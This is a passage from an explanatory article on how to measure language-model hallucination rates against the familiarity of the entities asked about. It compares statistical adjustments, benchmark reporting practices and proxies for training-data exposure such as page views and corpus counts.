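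Model B may still be the better choice for some users after the correction. Over all 200 questions, it gives 91 right answers and 29 wrong ones (14.5%), while Model A gives 130 right and 70 wrong (35%). Someone who can easily look up missing facts might prefer Model B, and someone who needs as many answers as possible and can check them might prefer Model A. The standardised rate has the narrower purpose of judging how far to trust an answer that a model has given about a head or tail entity.

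### Whether familiarity is a confounder

Abdallah and colleagues write that popularity can "confound" evaluation. In statistics, a confounder influences both a supposed cause and its outcome, which creates a misleading association between them. In a comparison of models, the supposed cause is the choice of model and the outcome is the error rate. If developers test their models on different questions, the mix of entities acts much like a confounder, because it differs between the models and affects their error rates.

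When all the models answer the same questions, they face the same mix of familiar and unfamiliar entities, so the mix cannot explain why one model scores better than another. It can still change the size of the difference, because two models may be almost equal on famous athletes and far apart on lower-league players. Statisticians call this effect modification, and they report it rather than remove it by adjustment, since the different gaps are real results.

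The objection is correct about popularity, because an entity's page views are the same for every model, but not about exposure, which depends on each model's training text. One model's training text may include several match reports about a lower-league player, while another's includes none. A comparison meant to find the model with the fewest wrong answers should keep this difference, because broader training text is one of the things that make a model better. A comparison meant to find which model behaves better when it lacks an answer needs to adjust for the difference, because the model with broader training text lacks answers less often.

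Abdallah and colleagues use "familiarity" more narrowly, to describe the wrong options in multiple-choice questions. Their benchmark, PopMCQ, varies the popularity of the three wrong options while keeping each question and its correct answer the same. This avoids the usual comparison between questions about famous entities and different questions about obscure ones.

On questions from MuSiQue, which require combining several facts, the popularity of the wrong options clearly affected two commercial models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but barely affected Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Claude got 58.7% right when all the wrong options were more popular than the answer and 67.3% when all were less popular, and Gemini got 55.4% and 64.6%. Llama got 45.5% and 44.9%, and DeepSeek got 31.1% and 30.9%.

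The change in accuracy is the better measure of how much popular wrong options mislead a model. Abdallah and colleagues emphasise a correlation of −0.89 between being right and choosing a popular option, but this is weaker evidence because, when every wrong option is more popular than the correct one, even a random error is a choice of a more popular option. Judged by the change in accuracy, popular wrong options misled the two commercial models but made little difference to the two small ones.

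### What total error rates leave out

Another objection is that users care only about the total error rate. If a company's customers ask only about famous footballers, it doesn't matter to them how a model handles obscure ones. The total is then the right figure, as long as the benchmark's questions cover the same mix of entities as the customers' questions.

Benchmark designers have reason to choose a different mix, because a test cannot separate the leading models if they all get nearly everything right. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes FACTS Parametric, a set of 2,104 questions that test recall without tools. Its designers checked that each question reflected widespread user interest and that Wikipedia contained the answer. They then selected questions that were difficult for a group of open models. The topics may resemble what people ask about, but the questions are harder than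 usual, so the total error rate overstates how often an ordinary user would get a wrong answer.

With separate error rates for head and tail entities, users whose mix of questions differs from the benchmark's can estimate their own overall error rate, which they can't do from a single published total. For someone who asks about head entities 95% of the time, Model A's expected error rate on attempted questions would be 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 60% = 12.5%.

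A more serious difficulty is that famous and obscure entities differ in more than familiarity. The questions about them may ask for different kinds of fact. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an album's artist is often better known than its record label. It also argues that a model's training text describes some types of entity, such as fictional characters, more fully than others, such as paintings. If most questions in a benchmark's head group ask for an album's artist and most in its tail group ask for the label, the gap between the two groups' scores partly reflects the kind of question.

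A question about a famous entity can also be hard. SimpleQA Verified asks which famous drummer opened a Wahoo's Fish Taco restaurant in Norco, California, in 2004. The answer, Travis Barker, is a well-known musician, but few texts are likely to mention his restaurant. Designers who select questions for difficulty may therefore choose obscure facts about familiar people, so a hard benchmark does not necessarily cover obscure entities.

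Some answers, such as nationalities, are also easier to guess than others, such as birthdays. If the tail group contains more questions about dates, a model that guesses will score lower on it even if it has learned equally little about both groups.

Reference answers can be wrong too. In one step, Haas and colleagues compared the sources for the answers to 1,218 SimpleQA questions and removed 145 (12%) because the question was ambiguous, the sources disagreed or the reference answer was unreliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score then rose from 54.0 to 56.5. They did not report whether these problems were more common for obscure entities, but that seems likely, since fewer sources are available for checking. If so, some apparent hallucinations about obscure people are correct answers that the benchmark marks as wrong.

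The deletion experiment by Kandpal and colleagues showed that the link between familiarity and error is real. But because of these differences, the gap between head and tail error rates does not measure the effect of familiarity alone.

### Ways to adjust for familiarity

Benchmark designers and analysts can deal with these problems by stratifying, matching, fitting a regression or standardising. Each method suits a different purpose.

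Stratifying means dividing the entities into groups of similar familiarity and scoring each group separately. It is the simplest method and the most transparent, because readers can see both error rates and apply their own weights. Its main drawback is that each group has fewer questions. At the usual 95% confidence level, an error rate of 60% from 100 questions has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, while Model B's 70% from only 20 questions has a margin of about 20 points. Jackson and colleagues similarly warn that the 600 questions they have made public are too few for reliable results in individual subject areas.

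The boundaries between strata are also somewhat arbitrary. An entity just above a boundary may be much more like the one just below it than like the most famous entity in its own group. Robertson and colleagues likewise criticise benchmarks with separate difficulty levels for grouping together questions of varying difficulty.

Matching makes the groups more alike in other respects. A designer might pair each famous footballer with an obscure one from the same country and decade, and ask for the birthplace of both. The type of question and the range of possible answers are then similar, so they explain less of the difference in error rates. However, entities without a good match drop out, and the result applies only to those that remain. Matching can also help with abstention, since an analyst can compare two models on only the questions that both attempted. For Models A and B, that would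 leave all the head questions but only 20 tail questions, and Model B's abstentions would determine which tail questions remain.

Regression can take several differences into account at once and doesn't need boundaries between groups. To compare two models, an analyst could fit a formula such as this one:

log-odds of a wrong answer = b₀ + b₁M + b₂F + b₃MF + b₄D

Here M is 0 for one model and 1 for the other, F is the logarithm of an entity's page views, and D is a measure of the question's difficulty. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a wrong answer to the chance of any other reply. The coefficient b₃ shows whether the gap between the models changes with familiarity. Without that term, the formula would force the gap to be constant on the log-odds scale, which could hide that a model does badly only on obscure entities. Page views measure exposure imperfectly,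 so adjusting for them does not remove all of its effect.

Standardising is useful when readers need a single number, but that number depends on the weights given to famous and obscure entities. Equal weights are convenient, but few people ask about both kinds equally often. Weights based on real queries would better predict the errors that users will meet. Standardising can also make results from different benchmarks more comparable, provided that "head" and "tail" mean about the same thing in each. If one benchmark counts a second-division footballer as head and another counts him as tail, using the same weights doesn't make their results comparable.

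Robertson and colleagues use a different kind of adjustment. KGHaluBench draws entities at random each time it runs, so some runs are harder than others. It estimates the difficulty of each question and adjusts the model's accuracy accordingly:

difficulty = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(Q − P)))

Q is the average complexity of the three facts the question asks for, P is the entity's popularity on a scale from 0 to 1, and α controls how sharply difficulty changes. If Q and P are equal, the difficulty is 0.5. For example, if α is 5 and Q is 0.5, the difficulty is 0.12 for a famous entity with a popularity of 0.9 and 0.88 for an obscure one with a popularity of 0.1.

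The popularity estimate combines seven statistics, including page views, the length of the entity's Wikipedia page and the number of sources for the facts about it. It also includes a weight for the type of entity. Robertson and colleagues calculate this weight from average scores on questions about that type, and they weight different kinds of fact by average scores too. This helps to make random tests comparable, but difficulty then depends partly on how earlier models performed, so a weakness that those models share counts as a property of the questions. The result is also still one number, from which readers cannot recover the error rates for famous and obscure entities.

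A designer can instead choose questions for which k is nearly fixed, so that no adjustment is needed. If every entity is invented, k is 0 and H equals a. If the model has already shown that it knows every answer, k is 1 and H equals s. Bang and colleagues do something similar by putting questions based on Wikipedia and questions about non-existent things in separate tasks. But a model hasn't necessarily learned a fact just because Wikipedia contains it, so k on the Wikipedia task is well below 1 for many models.

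### How current benchmarks and developers report hallucination

The main score on SimpleQA Verified is F1, the harmonic mean of accuracy over all questions and accuracy over attempted ones. A harmonic mean is a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two values. Haas and colleagues also publish the share of questions each model attempted, from which readers can calculate other rates. The table includes these rates for two models from 2025, with all figures except F1 as percentages.

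| | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 94.6 | 35.5 |
| Correct, of all | 50.9 | 19.2 |
| Wrong, of all | 43.7 | 16.3 |
| Wrong, of attempted | 46.2 | 45.9 |
| Wrong, of not correct | 89.0 | 20.2 |
| F1 | 52.3 | 28.3 |

GPT-5 has a much higher F1 because it gave many more correct answers. The two models were wrong on about the same share of the questions they attempted. But on questions they didn't answer correctly, GPT-5 gave a wrong answer, rather than declining to answer, more than four times as often as Claude Opus 4. The similar error rates on attempted questions don't show equal ability, since Claude Opus 4 attempted only about a third of the questions and may have skipped the ones it was least likely to get right.

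AA-Omniscience comes closer to separating knowledge from behaviour, because its leaderboard reports accuracy, the hallucination rate and the net score separately. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy contributes 10% of the total in the company's general ranking of models, and 100% minus the hallucination rate contributes another 5%. Scoring the two separately is better than using the net score alone, though a model that abstained on every question would still get the full 5%.

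On the October 2026 leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, a hallucination rate of about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but was not among the top three by net score, so it cannot have answered more than about half of the questions correctly. Which model looks best therefore depends on whether a reader cares most about how much a model knows, how often it answers wrongly, or what it does when it doesn't know the answer.

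Developers also publish hallucination figures in system cards, which describe the testing of a new model. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the model's accuracy as 70.2% on SimpleQA Verified and 70.8% on AA-Omniscience. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the remaining replies were wrong answers or abstentions.

*Honesty & Hallucinations* also gives the share of abstentions for another test, ECLeKTic. Its questions come from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when its designers collected them, and Anthropic extended it to 12 languages. Mythos Preview answered 12.1% of the questions wrongly and was "unsure" on 55.2%. If the remaining 32.7% were all correct, the model was wrong on about 27% of the questions it attempted. A fact from an article in one language is likely to be less familiar in the others, so this test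 comes close to measuring familiarity, but it varies the language rather than the fame of the entity.

OpenAI's system cards count errors in two ways, by claim and by reply. Aigazine, a news site, reports that on prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations, 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect and 5.8% of its replies contained at least one major error. The second figure is higher because a reply usually contains several claims. If errors were independent and all major, replies of about seven claims each would produce these two figures.

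The share of claims that are wrong is easily confused with the share of replies that contain an error. *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025), a news article, reports that 9.6% of GPT-5's claims were incorrect and concludes that about one in ten replies could contain a hallucination. If the typical reply makes several claims, the share of replies with an error is probably higher. Aigazine gives a much lower figure for GPT-5 Thinking, 1.1% of claims. Differences in model version, prompts or web search access could all contribute to the gap. Neither figure is comparable with the 43.7% of SimpleQA Verified questions that GPT-5 answered wrongly, because those questions are deliberately hard and each asks for a single fact.

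None of these published figures separates famous entities from obscure ones. Jackson and colleagues report results by subject area and programming language. Haas and colleagues label their questions by topic, by type of answer and by whether they require reasoning or several steps, but not by the popularity of their subjects. They have released all 1,000 questions, so anyone could add page views for each subject and calculate separate error rates. The group of famous entities would probably be small, as SimpleQA consists mostly of niche questions. The same analysis of AA-Omniscience would be harder for outsiders because Artificial Analysis keeps most of its questions private.

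## Estimating familiarity from page views, links and public text

To split a benchmark's questions by familiarity, a designer needs a number for each entity. Exposure is the natural choice, but outsiders can count it only for the few models whose training text is public. For other models, researchers use proxies they can measure without access to the model or its training text. The main ones are Wikipedia page views, links between Wikipedia articles, statements in a database of facts, search-engine hits and mentions in a public body of text. To sort entities into groups, a proxy only has to rank them in roughly the same order as exposure would.

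### Page views

Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, publishes how often people open each article. A researcher adds up the views of the entity's article over a chosen period. The total tracks exposure if people read most about the entities they write most about, which is not always so. The agency photographer has high exposure, but few people may look her up. An actor in a new television series may attract millions of readers within weeks, before much text about him exists. An entity with no Wikipedia article has no page views.

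Mozafari and colleagues ran the most direct test of page views as part of their work measuring OLMo's exposure to entities. They randomly drew 5,000 entities of each of five types from Wikidata, a public database of facts maintained by volunteers and automatic imports. They then counted mentions of each entity, using GPT-4.1 to screen out ambiguous aliases, and kept the 200 entities of each type with the fewest mentions and the 200 with the most, for a total of 2,000. The page views start in July 2015, when the records begin.

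They measured agreement by Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the same items. It is 1 if the orderings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The table gives their results, and its last column adds a calculation explained below.

| Type | All 400 | 200 least exposed | 200 most exposed | All 400, if page views separated the two groups perfectly |
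|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.820 | 0.003 | 0.557 | 0.820 |
| Places | 0.826 | −0.022 | 0.701 | 0.835 |
| Organisations | 0.732 | 0.119 | 0.280 | 0.800 |
| Art | 0.713 | 0.137 | 0.160 | 0.787 |
| Products | 0.688 | 0.269 | 0.343 | 0.827 |
| Average | 0.755 | 0.101 | 0.408 | 0.814 |

Mozafari and colleagues conclude from the average of 0.755 that exposure and Wikipedia popularity agree strongly. Much of that figure comes from the sampling. They left out the middle 4,600 entities of each type, so page views mainly had to tell very common names from very rare ones. A proxy that did this perfectly but ordered the entities at random within each group would already have a correlation of 0.75. If it also ordered them partly correctly within the groups, the overall correlation would be:

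ρ(all) = 0.75 + 0.125 × [ρ(least exposed) + ρ(most exposed)]

The last column of the table applies this formula. For people, the result matches the reported value, so practically every highly exposed person must have had more page views than every little-exposed one. For products, the reported 0.688 is well below the formula's 0.827, so page views place a fair number of products in the wrong exposure group.

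The correlation across all 5,000 entities of a type is probably lower than 0.755. If the logarithms of exposure and page views followed a joint normal distribution, a rank correlation of about 0.5 across the whole sample would produce 0.755 in the two extreme groups. Real counts do not follow that distribution exactly, so 0.5 is a rough estimate.

The low correlations within the groups have the opposite problem, because correlations weaken when the range is narrow. Height predicts weight fairly well among adults in general but hardly at all among adults between 170 and 172 cm tall, because small differences in height matter less than everything else that affects weight. The 200 least exposed entities are the bottom 4% of a random sample, and many may have only a handful of mentions, so chance and counting errors can easily change their order. The correlation of 0.10 therefore doesn't mean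 that page views fail to distinguish an entity with five mentions from one with 5,000.

The narrow range is only part of the explanation. Popularity rankings that the researchers obtained from the OLMo models correlated with exposure at about 0.3 in the same group, so page views missed some real differences. On this evidence, page views separate famous people and places from obscure ones well, work less well for products and works of art, and rank obscure entities poorly.

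### Links and database statements

Another way to estimate exposure is to count the links to an entity's article from elsewhere in Wikipedia. This works if Wikipedia's editors link to an entity about as often as other writers mention it. The count does little to distinguish between obscure entities, because many of them have few links or none. In the Wikipedia text that Gottesman and colleagues labelled, about 3 million of the 7.3 million entities have no incoming link, another million have just one, and only about 13,000 have more than a thousand.

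Links also form a graph, in which entities are points and the links between them are lines. Centrality measures describe how well connected a point is. The simplest is degree, the number of lines that meet at the point. Others, such as PageRank, give more weight to links from well-connected points.

Wikidata is a similar graph, in which each statement connects a subject to an object through a relation, as in "Dante, place of birth, Florence". The number of statements about an entity is a measure of its familiarity if contributors add more statements about entities that appear in more text. Bulk imports weaken that correlation. For example, importing census data can add a population figure for every decade to a small village's entry, though few people ever write about the village.

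He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, tested this proxy on a large subset of Wikidata. They counted how often each entity appears there as the subject or object of a statement (its degree), then counted matches for its names in Dolma, an 11-terabyte collection of public text used to train OLMo models. The two counts had a Spearman correlation of only 0.255, and their logarithms had a Pearson correlation of 0.291.

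The 0.255 is not directly comparable with the 0.755 for page views, because He and colleagues included entities from the whole range rather than just the two extremes. Their Dolma counts are also noisier. They added up the hits for every alias without screening out ambiguous ones, so a village that shares its name with a common surname would appear to have high exposure. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from errors in the text counts rather than from Wikidata. Even so, 0.255 is low enough to make Wikidata degree a doubtful basis for calling an entity obscure. The test did not include incoming Wikipedia links or PageRank, which might do better or worse.

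### Search-engine hits

A researcher can also search the web for an entity's exact name and record the number of results. This method suits entities that have no Wikipedia article. It assumes that the pages in the search engine's index resemble the web pages in the model's training text, and that the reported number is roughly right, though the number Google displays is an estimate.

*All Entities are Not Created Equal* (Deshmukh, Umadi et al., 2024) compares Google hits for about 2,000 expressions with their counts in five public text collections. The Spearman correlation was between 0.954 and 0.961 for the four large collections (C4, the Pile, RedPajama and Dolma). For BookCorpus, which is much smaller, it was 0.583, mainly because many of the expressions never occur there. Among those that do, the correlation was as high as 0.88.

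These correlations are so high partly because the expressions tested differ widely in frequency. They came from a dataset for classifying phrases and ranged from "the film" to "the Baton Rouge police chief and the serial murder task force". Any large collection of English text will contain the first phrase very often and the second almost never. Lower-league footballers differ far less in frequency, so search hits would probably rank them much less accurately.

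Deshmukh and colleagues also checked whether the date of the search matters. They divided the expressions into four groups by number of hits, once with results up to 2018 and once with results up to 2024. Fewer than 2% of the expressions changed group. A list with many current athletes or new products would presumably change more.

Search hits also predict errors. *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (Yang, Sun and Wan, 2023) introduced the PHD benchmark, for which ChatGPT wrote a short encyclopaedia article about each of 300 entities. Annotators found false or unverifiable content in 14 of the 100 articles about entities with more than a million Google results, 24 of the 100 about entities with 100,000 to a million, and 40 of the 100 about entities with fewer than 100,000. Part of this rise may come from counting unverifiable content as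 non-factual, because true claims about obscure entities are harder to verify.

### Counts in a public corpus

The proxy most similar to exposure is the number of times an entity appears in a public corpus, a large body of text that anyone can download and search. Scanning the whole corpus for every name would take too long, so researchers build an index first. Infini-gram, the tool that Mozafari and colleagues used, relies on a suffix array, which lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow. All occurrences of "Robert Lewandowski" are therefore adjacent in the list. To count them, the program finds the first and the last by repeatedly halving the list. Finding each one takes about 43 halvings, even for 7.4 trillion tokens.

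Building the index takes the most resources. Mozafari and colleagues needed 16 large machines for a week, and their index took up about 50 terabytes, nearly twice the size of the text. In work by He and colleagues, a compressed index called an FM-index reduced Dolma from 11 terabytes to 4. Looking up 100 entities took 20 minutes, compared with 20 hours for an ordinary text search. Many researchers can avoid this work because Infini-gram has a public service with ready-made indexes of several corpora. Another toolkit, What's In My Big Data, offers counts and searches of open corpora.

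A public corpus can stand in for an undisclosed one only if the two mention entities in similar proportions. Public corpora tend to resemble one another in this respect. Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to each TriviaQA question in five public corpora. The Spearman correlations between these counts were 0.94 to 0.97 among the four larger corpora and 0.87 to 0.91 between those and Wikipedia, although different groups had assembled the corpora by different methods.

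This agreement may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers ran the same entity-linking program on all five corpora. If the program regularly confused two people, it would do so in every corpus, and the counts would all contain the same error. The comparison also includes few very obscure facts, because most TriviaQA questions are about facts with between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents in such collections.

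Agreement is bound to be worse for rare entities, since a smaller corpus can miss them by chance. Suppose that web text mentions a minor athlete at random, once per 100 gigabytes on average. The chance of finding no mention of him would be 5% in C4, which has 305 gigabytes, and 68% in OpenWebText, which has 39. GPT-3's training text is secret, so Kandpal and colleagues estimated counts for it by scaling up the OpenWebText counts to its presumed size. Scaling doesn't change the order of the entities, and a count of zero remains zero. Because of the uncertainty, they put the GPT-3 results in an appendix.

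### Aliases and shared names

All text counts depend on which strings are taken to refer to the entity. A search for only "New York City" misses every "NYC". Chan and colleagues therefore added together the counts for "U.S.A.", "United States" and "the U.S." when they counted mentions of countries. Christoph and colleagues found that reducing words to their dictionary forms greatly improved the matching of aliases. Capitalization also affects counts, because Infini-gram counts "the film" and "The film" separately.

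Adding aliases can cause overcounting when other things share them. A search for "Jordan" finds the country, the river and the basketball player. Screening out ambiguous aliases avoids this but discards genuine mentions, so the count is too low for entities that writers usually call by a short name. Screening doesn't help if the main name is ambiguous. A painting called *Summer* would appear to have far more exposure than it does, which may be one reason page views and exposure agreed less well for works of art than for people.

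Entity linking can often tell which Jordan a text refers to, though it also makes mistakes. Even a perfect search for names would miss indirect mentions. In the text labelled by Gottesman and colleagues, at least 82 million of the 400 million mentions were found only by the program that links words such as "he" to an entity. Some of those may be names that the other methods missed, but a count of names still leaves out a good deal of what a model reads about an entity.

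### Counting an entity or one of its names

Whether to add up mentions of all of an entity's names depends on how models store facts. If a model learned facts separately for each name, its accuracy on a question about "NYT" would depend only on how often "NYT" appeared in its training data. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* with RedirectQA, a dataset that uses Wikipedia redirects, which take someone who types "NYT" to the article on *The New York Times*. Each question appears once with the article's title and at least once with another name, while the fact and the correct answer stay the same.

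Using a different name for the same entity often changed whether the model answered correctly. In a pilot test on PopQA questions, Pythia-12B (an open model) was right with one name and wrong with the other in 23.7% of 14,489 pairs. It correctly called David Guetta a DJ but called Jack Back, a pseudonym of his, an actor. Sometimes it did better with an alternative name than with the Wikipedia title. It answered that José García Castro played baseball, but correctly answered football when the question called him Pepillo II. In the main tests, on 13 models, differences in spelling, accents and punctuation mattered less than abbreviations and alternative names.

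For models with public training text, Nishida and colleagues ran an entity linker on that text and counted each entity's mentions in two ways. Entity frequency includes mentions under any name, while surface frequency includes only mentions that use the name in the question. The table shows how the logarithm of each count correlated with Pythia-12B's accuracy. The adjusted rows are partial correlations, which control for the other count.

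| | Question uses the Wikipedia title | Question uses another name |
|---|---|---|
| Entity frequency | 0.244 | 0.196 |
| Surface frequency | 0.197 | 0.146 |
| Entity frequency, adjusted | 0.148 | 0.146 |
| Surface frequency, adjusted | −0.009 | 0.064 |

When the question used the Wikipedia title, the frequency of that title added no information once entity frequency was known. Text about an entity under one name apparently helps a model answer questions that use another. When the question used a different name, both entity frequency and the frequency of that name (surface frequency) mattered, and in the largest OLMo 2 model surface frequency mattered more (0.114 against 0.065 after adjustment). A benchmark should therefore combine the counts for all of an entity's names and, if it uses nicknames or abbreviations, also record how common each one is.

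All these correlations are weak, partly because each is based on only two versions of a question, so a model's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The analysis is also of little use for the rarest names, because Nishida and colleagues, like Kandpal and colleagues, dropped every case with a count of zero. That left only 4,284 of the 30,560 combinations of fact and name for Pythia.

### Dates, languages and repeated text

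A proxy can also cover the wrong period. Page views since 2015 miss the attention an athlete received at his peak in 2005, though the training text may well include newspaper reports from that year. A corpus collected in 2024 contains nothing about a player who debuted in 2025, so his count is zero even if a newer model was trained on hundreds of match reports about him. Counts of page views and search hits should therefore stop at the tested model's cut-off date, and entities that became known after the public corpus was collected need a different proxy.

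Language causes similar errors. He et al. kept only names written in unaccented Latin letters, so they could count the Polish city of Łódź only where a text spelled it "Lodz". Kandpal et al. counted only English documents for BLOOM, which learned from text in many languages. The lower-league players in Brzezinka's test probably have few readers on English Wikipedia, but page views on Polish Wikipedia might show large differences between them. The proxy should cover the languages that the model learned from, especially for models built for a single country.

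Finally, a public corpus may contain text in different proportions from the model's training text. Developers often remove duplicates and low-quality pages, and they may train several times on sources they consider reliable. If a public corpus contains a thousand copies of a press release and the developer kept one, the company it describes will seem much more familiar to the model than it is. The publishers' opt-outs that Haas and colleagues found can also make a public corpus differ from the training text. These differences tend to average out for famous entities, which appear in many sources.

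### Whether public counts carry over to a closed model

Nobody outside the company can compare a public count with a closed model's real exposure, so researchers can only test whether the count predicts how the model behaves. He et al. did this with relations that hold in both directions, such as marriage. If A is married to B, then B is married to A, so a model should accept both statements equally often. Using the Dolma counts, they chose couples in which one partner's name occurred at least 100,000 times and the other's at most 1,000 times.

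OLMo2-32B accepted 65% of these true statements when the more frequent name came first and 38% when the rarer one did. Llama-3.1-8B (62% and 44%) and Qwen2.5-7B (69% and 54%), whose training text is undisclosed, showed the same pattern. The gap was smaller when the rarer name had 10,000 to 100,000 mentions, and it disappeared when both names were frequent. Places that border each other were an exception. In the most unequal of these pairs, Llama and Qwen did slightly better with the rarer name first.

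The Dolma counts are thus informative even about models that may not have trained on Dolma. But in the most unequal pairs, one name was at least 100 times as frequent as the other, and it would also be the more common name in almost any other large collection of web text. The test supports roughly dividing names into frequent and rare, but not ranking the rare ones.

*QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied counts from public text to commercial models. Its system uses OLMo-2's training text, about 4 trillion tokens, to decide when a model should search Wikipedia. Before the model answers, the system checks how often the entities in the question occur in that text, and it looks up documents if the average is below 1,000. After each sentence, it checks whether the entities that the sentence connects ever occur within the same 1,000 tokens. If they never do, it looks up documents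 and has the model rewrite the sentence. In one case, a model confidently named Mario Camerini as the director of a film, and the system flagged the mistake because the training text never mentions him and the film together.

For each model, the table compares the method's percentage of exactly correct answers with that of the best competing method. The questions come from two established collections and require combining several facts.

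| Model | 2WikiMultihopQA, best rival | 2WikiMultihopQA, QuCo-RAG | HotpotQA, best rival | HotpotQA, QuCo-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-32B | 37.4 | 46.8 | 30.8 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 35.9 | 50.0 | 38.6 | 41.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5 | 38.4 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.0 | 64.6 | 40.1 | 48.2 |
| GPT-5-chat | 51.0 | 59.7 | 42.9 | 48.4 |

Every model improved, although only OLMo-2 is known to have trained on the text that the system searched. Min and colleagues attribute the other models' gains to overlap between training corpora, which draw on shared sources such as Wikipedia, books and general web crawls.

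Another possible explanation is that two entities that never occur together in 4 trillion tokens are probably unconnected in reality, so the check on each sentence can catch false claims even from a model trained on completely different text. The check on the question's entities comes closer to estimating exposure, but it contributed less. Removing it lowered OLMo-2-7B's score on 2WikiMultihopQA by 2.5 points, while removing the check on each sentence lowered it by 5.1 points. The researchers did not report the same comparison for the closed models in their main results. The system also performed about equally well with any threshold from 1,000 to 10 million mentions, so it hardly depended on accurate counts.

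Open models allow a stricter test. Researchers could estimate exposure from an independently collected corpus, as if OLMo's training text were secret, and then measure how much worse that estimate predicts OLMo's errors than the true count of mentions in the training text does. Doing this separately for entities with fewer than 100 mentions would show how rare an entity can be before the public count can no longer replace the true one.

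## Estimating familiarity from the model itself

Page views and text counts give an entity the same value for every model. Researchers can also estimate familiarity from the tested model itself, because a name that appeared often in its training data may affect what it writes, the probabilities it assigns to individual tokens and its internal activity. Anyone can read a commercial model's replies, but most companies do not release these probabilities. Outsiders can examine internal activity only if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

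### Asking the model

The simplest method is to ask a model how popular an entity is. Mozafari and colleagues asked two OLMo models to rate each entity's popularity as a whole number between 0 and 1,000, and averaged three replies per entity. They also asked the models which of two entities was more popular, requiring a short reason for each choice, and took the majority answer out of three for each pair.

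The researchers turned these verdicts into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each entity i a strength s and assumes that:

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

An entity with a strength of 3 should therefore beat one with a strength of 1 three times out of four. A program finds the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable and ranks the entities by them. If every pair is compared equally often, this gives the same order as counting wins. Estimating strengths is more useful when a designer can compare only some of the pairs, because it accounts for the strength of each entity's opponents.

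The number of prompts required limits how many entities can be compared in pairs, since 400 entities form 79,800 pairs and 5,000 form about 12.5 million. Mozafari and colleagues therefore used only 400 entities of each type, which reduced the number of prompts from about 750 million to 4.8 million.

The table shows the Spearman correlation between each ranking and the entities' true exposure, averaged over the five types of entity. The researchers had counted this exposure in OLMo's training text.

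| Ranking | All 400 | 200 least exposed | 200 most exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, scores | 0.614 | 0.235 | 0.302 |
| OLMo-3-7B, pairs | 0.737 | 0.283 | 0.450 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, scores | 0.753 | 0.243 | 0.358 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, pairs | 0.795 | 0.308 | 0.509 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.755 | 0.101 | 0.408 |

For both models, comparing entities in pairs worked better than scoring them individually. One likely reason is that a model has no fixed scale across prompts, so the difference between a score of 600 for one painter and 650 for another may mean little.

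The larger model's pairwise ranking also did better than page views. Both overall correlations are high partly because the sample leaves out entities of medium exposure. If each method had separated common names from rare ones perfectly and kept its order within each group, the overall correlation would have been 0.852 for the model and 0.814 for page views. The actual correlations are each about 0.06 lower, so the model was better at ordering entities within each group but no better at separating common names from rare ones.

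Even there, the method orders the rarest entities only roughly. A correlation of 0.31 means one ranking accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the other. For people alone, the correlation was only 0.14. A designer could use this method to place lower-league players below internationals, but not to rank lower-league players against each other.

The question was also about popularity in the world, so a model could answer it even if the name rarely appeared in its training text. The prompts listed each entity's aliases, which may have helped the models because famous entities tend to have more of them. A model might also infer that a village is obscure because its name sounds like a village's. Still, Chan and colleagues found that models can use frequency as a shortcut when comparing something else, such as the areas of two countries. The shortcut often works, since the logarithms of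 a country's area and of its mentions in OLMo-2's training text correlate at 0.62. Frequency is more directly related to popularity, so models could use the same shortcut here.

Mozafari and colleagues tested only OLMo models because they needed public training text to check the rankings. It is unknown whether a commercial model's ranking matches its own exposure to the entities in training equally well. Post-training might, for example, lead it to give cautious, middling scores.

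Asking a model directly whether it knows an entity seems less reliable. Ferrando and colleagues gave Gemma 2 models yes-or-no questions that began "Are you sure you know" and named a player, film, city or song. The models leaned towards "yes" even when they had failed every test question about the entity.

Another text-only method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. In his Bielik study, Brzezinka collected five answers about each athlete and had another model group those with the same meaning. He then calculated semantic entropy, which is zero if all the answers fall into one group and rises as they spread over more groups. If a model describes the same athlete as a goalkeeper, a cyclist and a boxer in different answers, it is probably making up the details.

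Semantic entropy separated famous athletes from obscure real ones with scores of 0.83 to 0.93 across the four Bielik models. The score is the chance that the measure correctly orders one randomly chosen name from each group. Scores for separating famous athletes from invented ones were 0.71 to 0.83. The models' answers varied more for obscure athletes than for invented ones, perhaps because a model repeatedly gives the same false identity to an invented name that resembles a famous one.

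*Zero-Resource Hallucination Prevention for Large Language Models* (Luo, Xiao and Ma, 2023) proposed Self-Familiarity, an early method that tests whether a model's description of an entity is specific enough to identify it. The model first explains each name or concept in a question. A program then removes the name from the explanation and asks the model to identify what it describes. The probability of the original name is the familiarity score, and the model declines the question if the scores are too low. "A Polish footballer who plays in midfield" fits thousands of people, so a model that can give only that description of a player would be unlikely to recover his name. The score requires token probabilities, but a tester who sees only the model's text could instead count how often it guesses correctly.

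### The probability of a name

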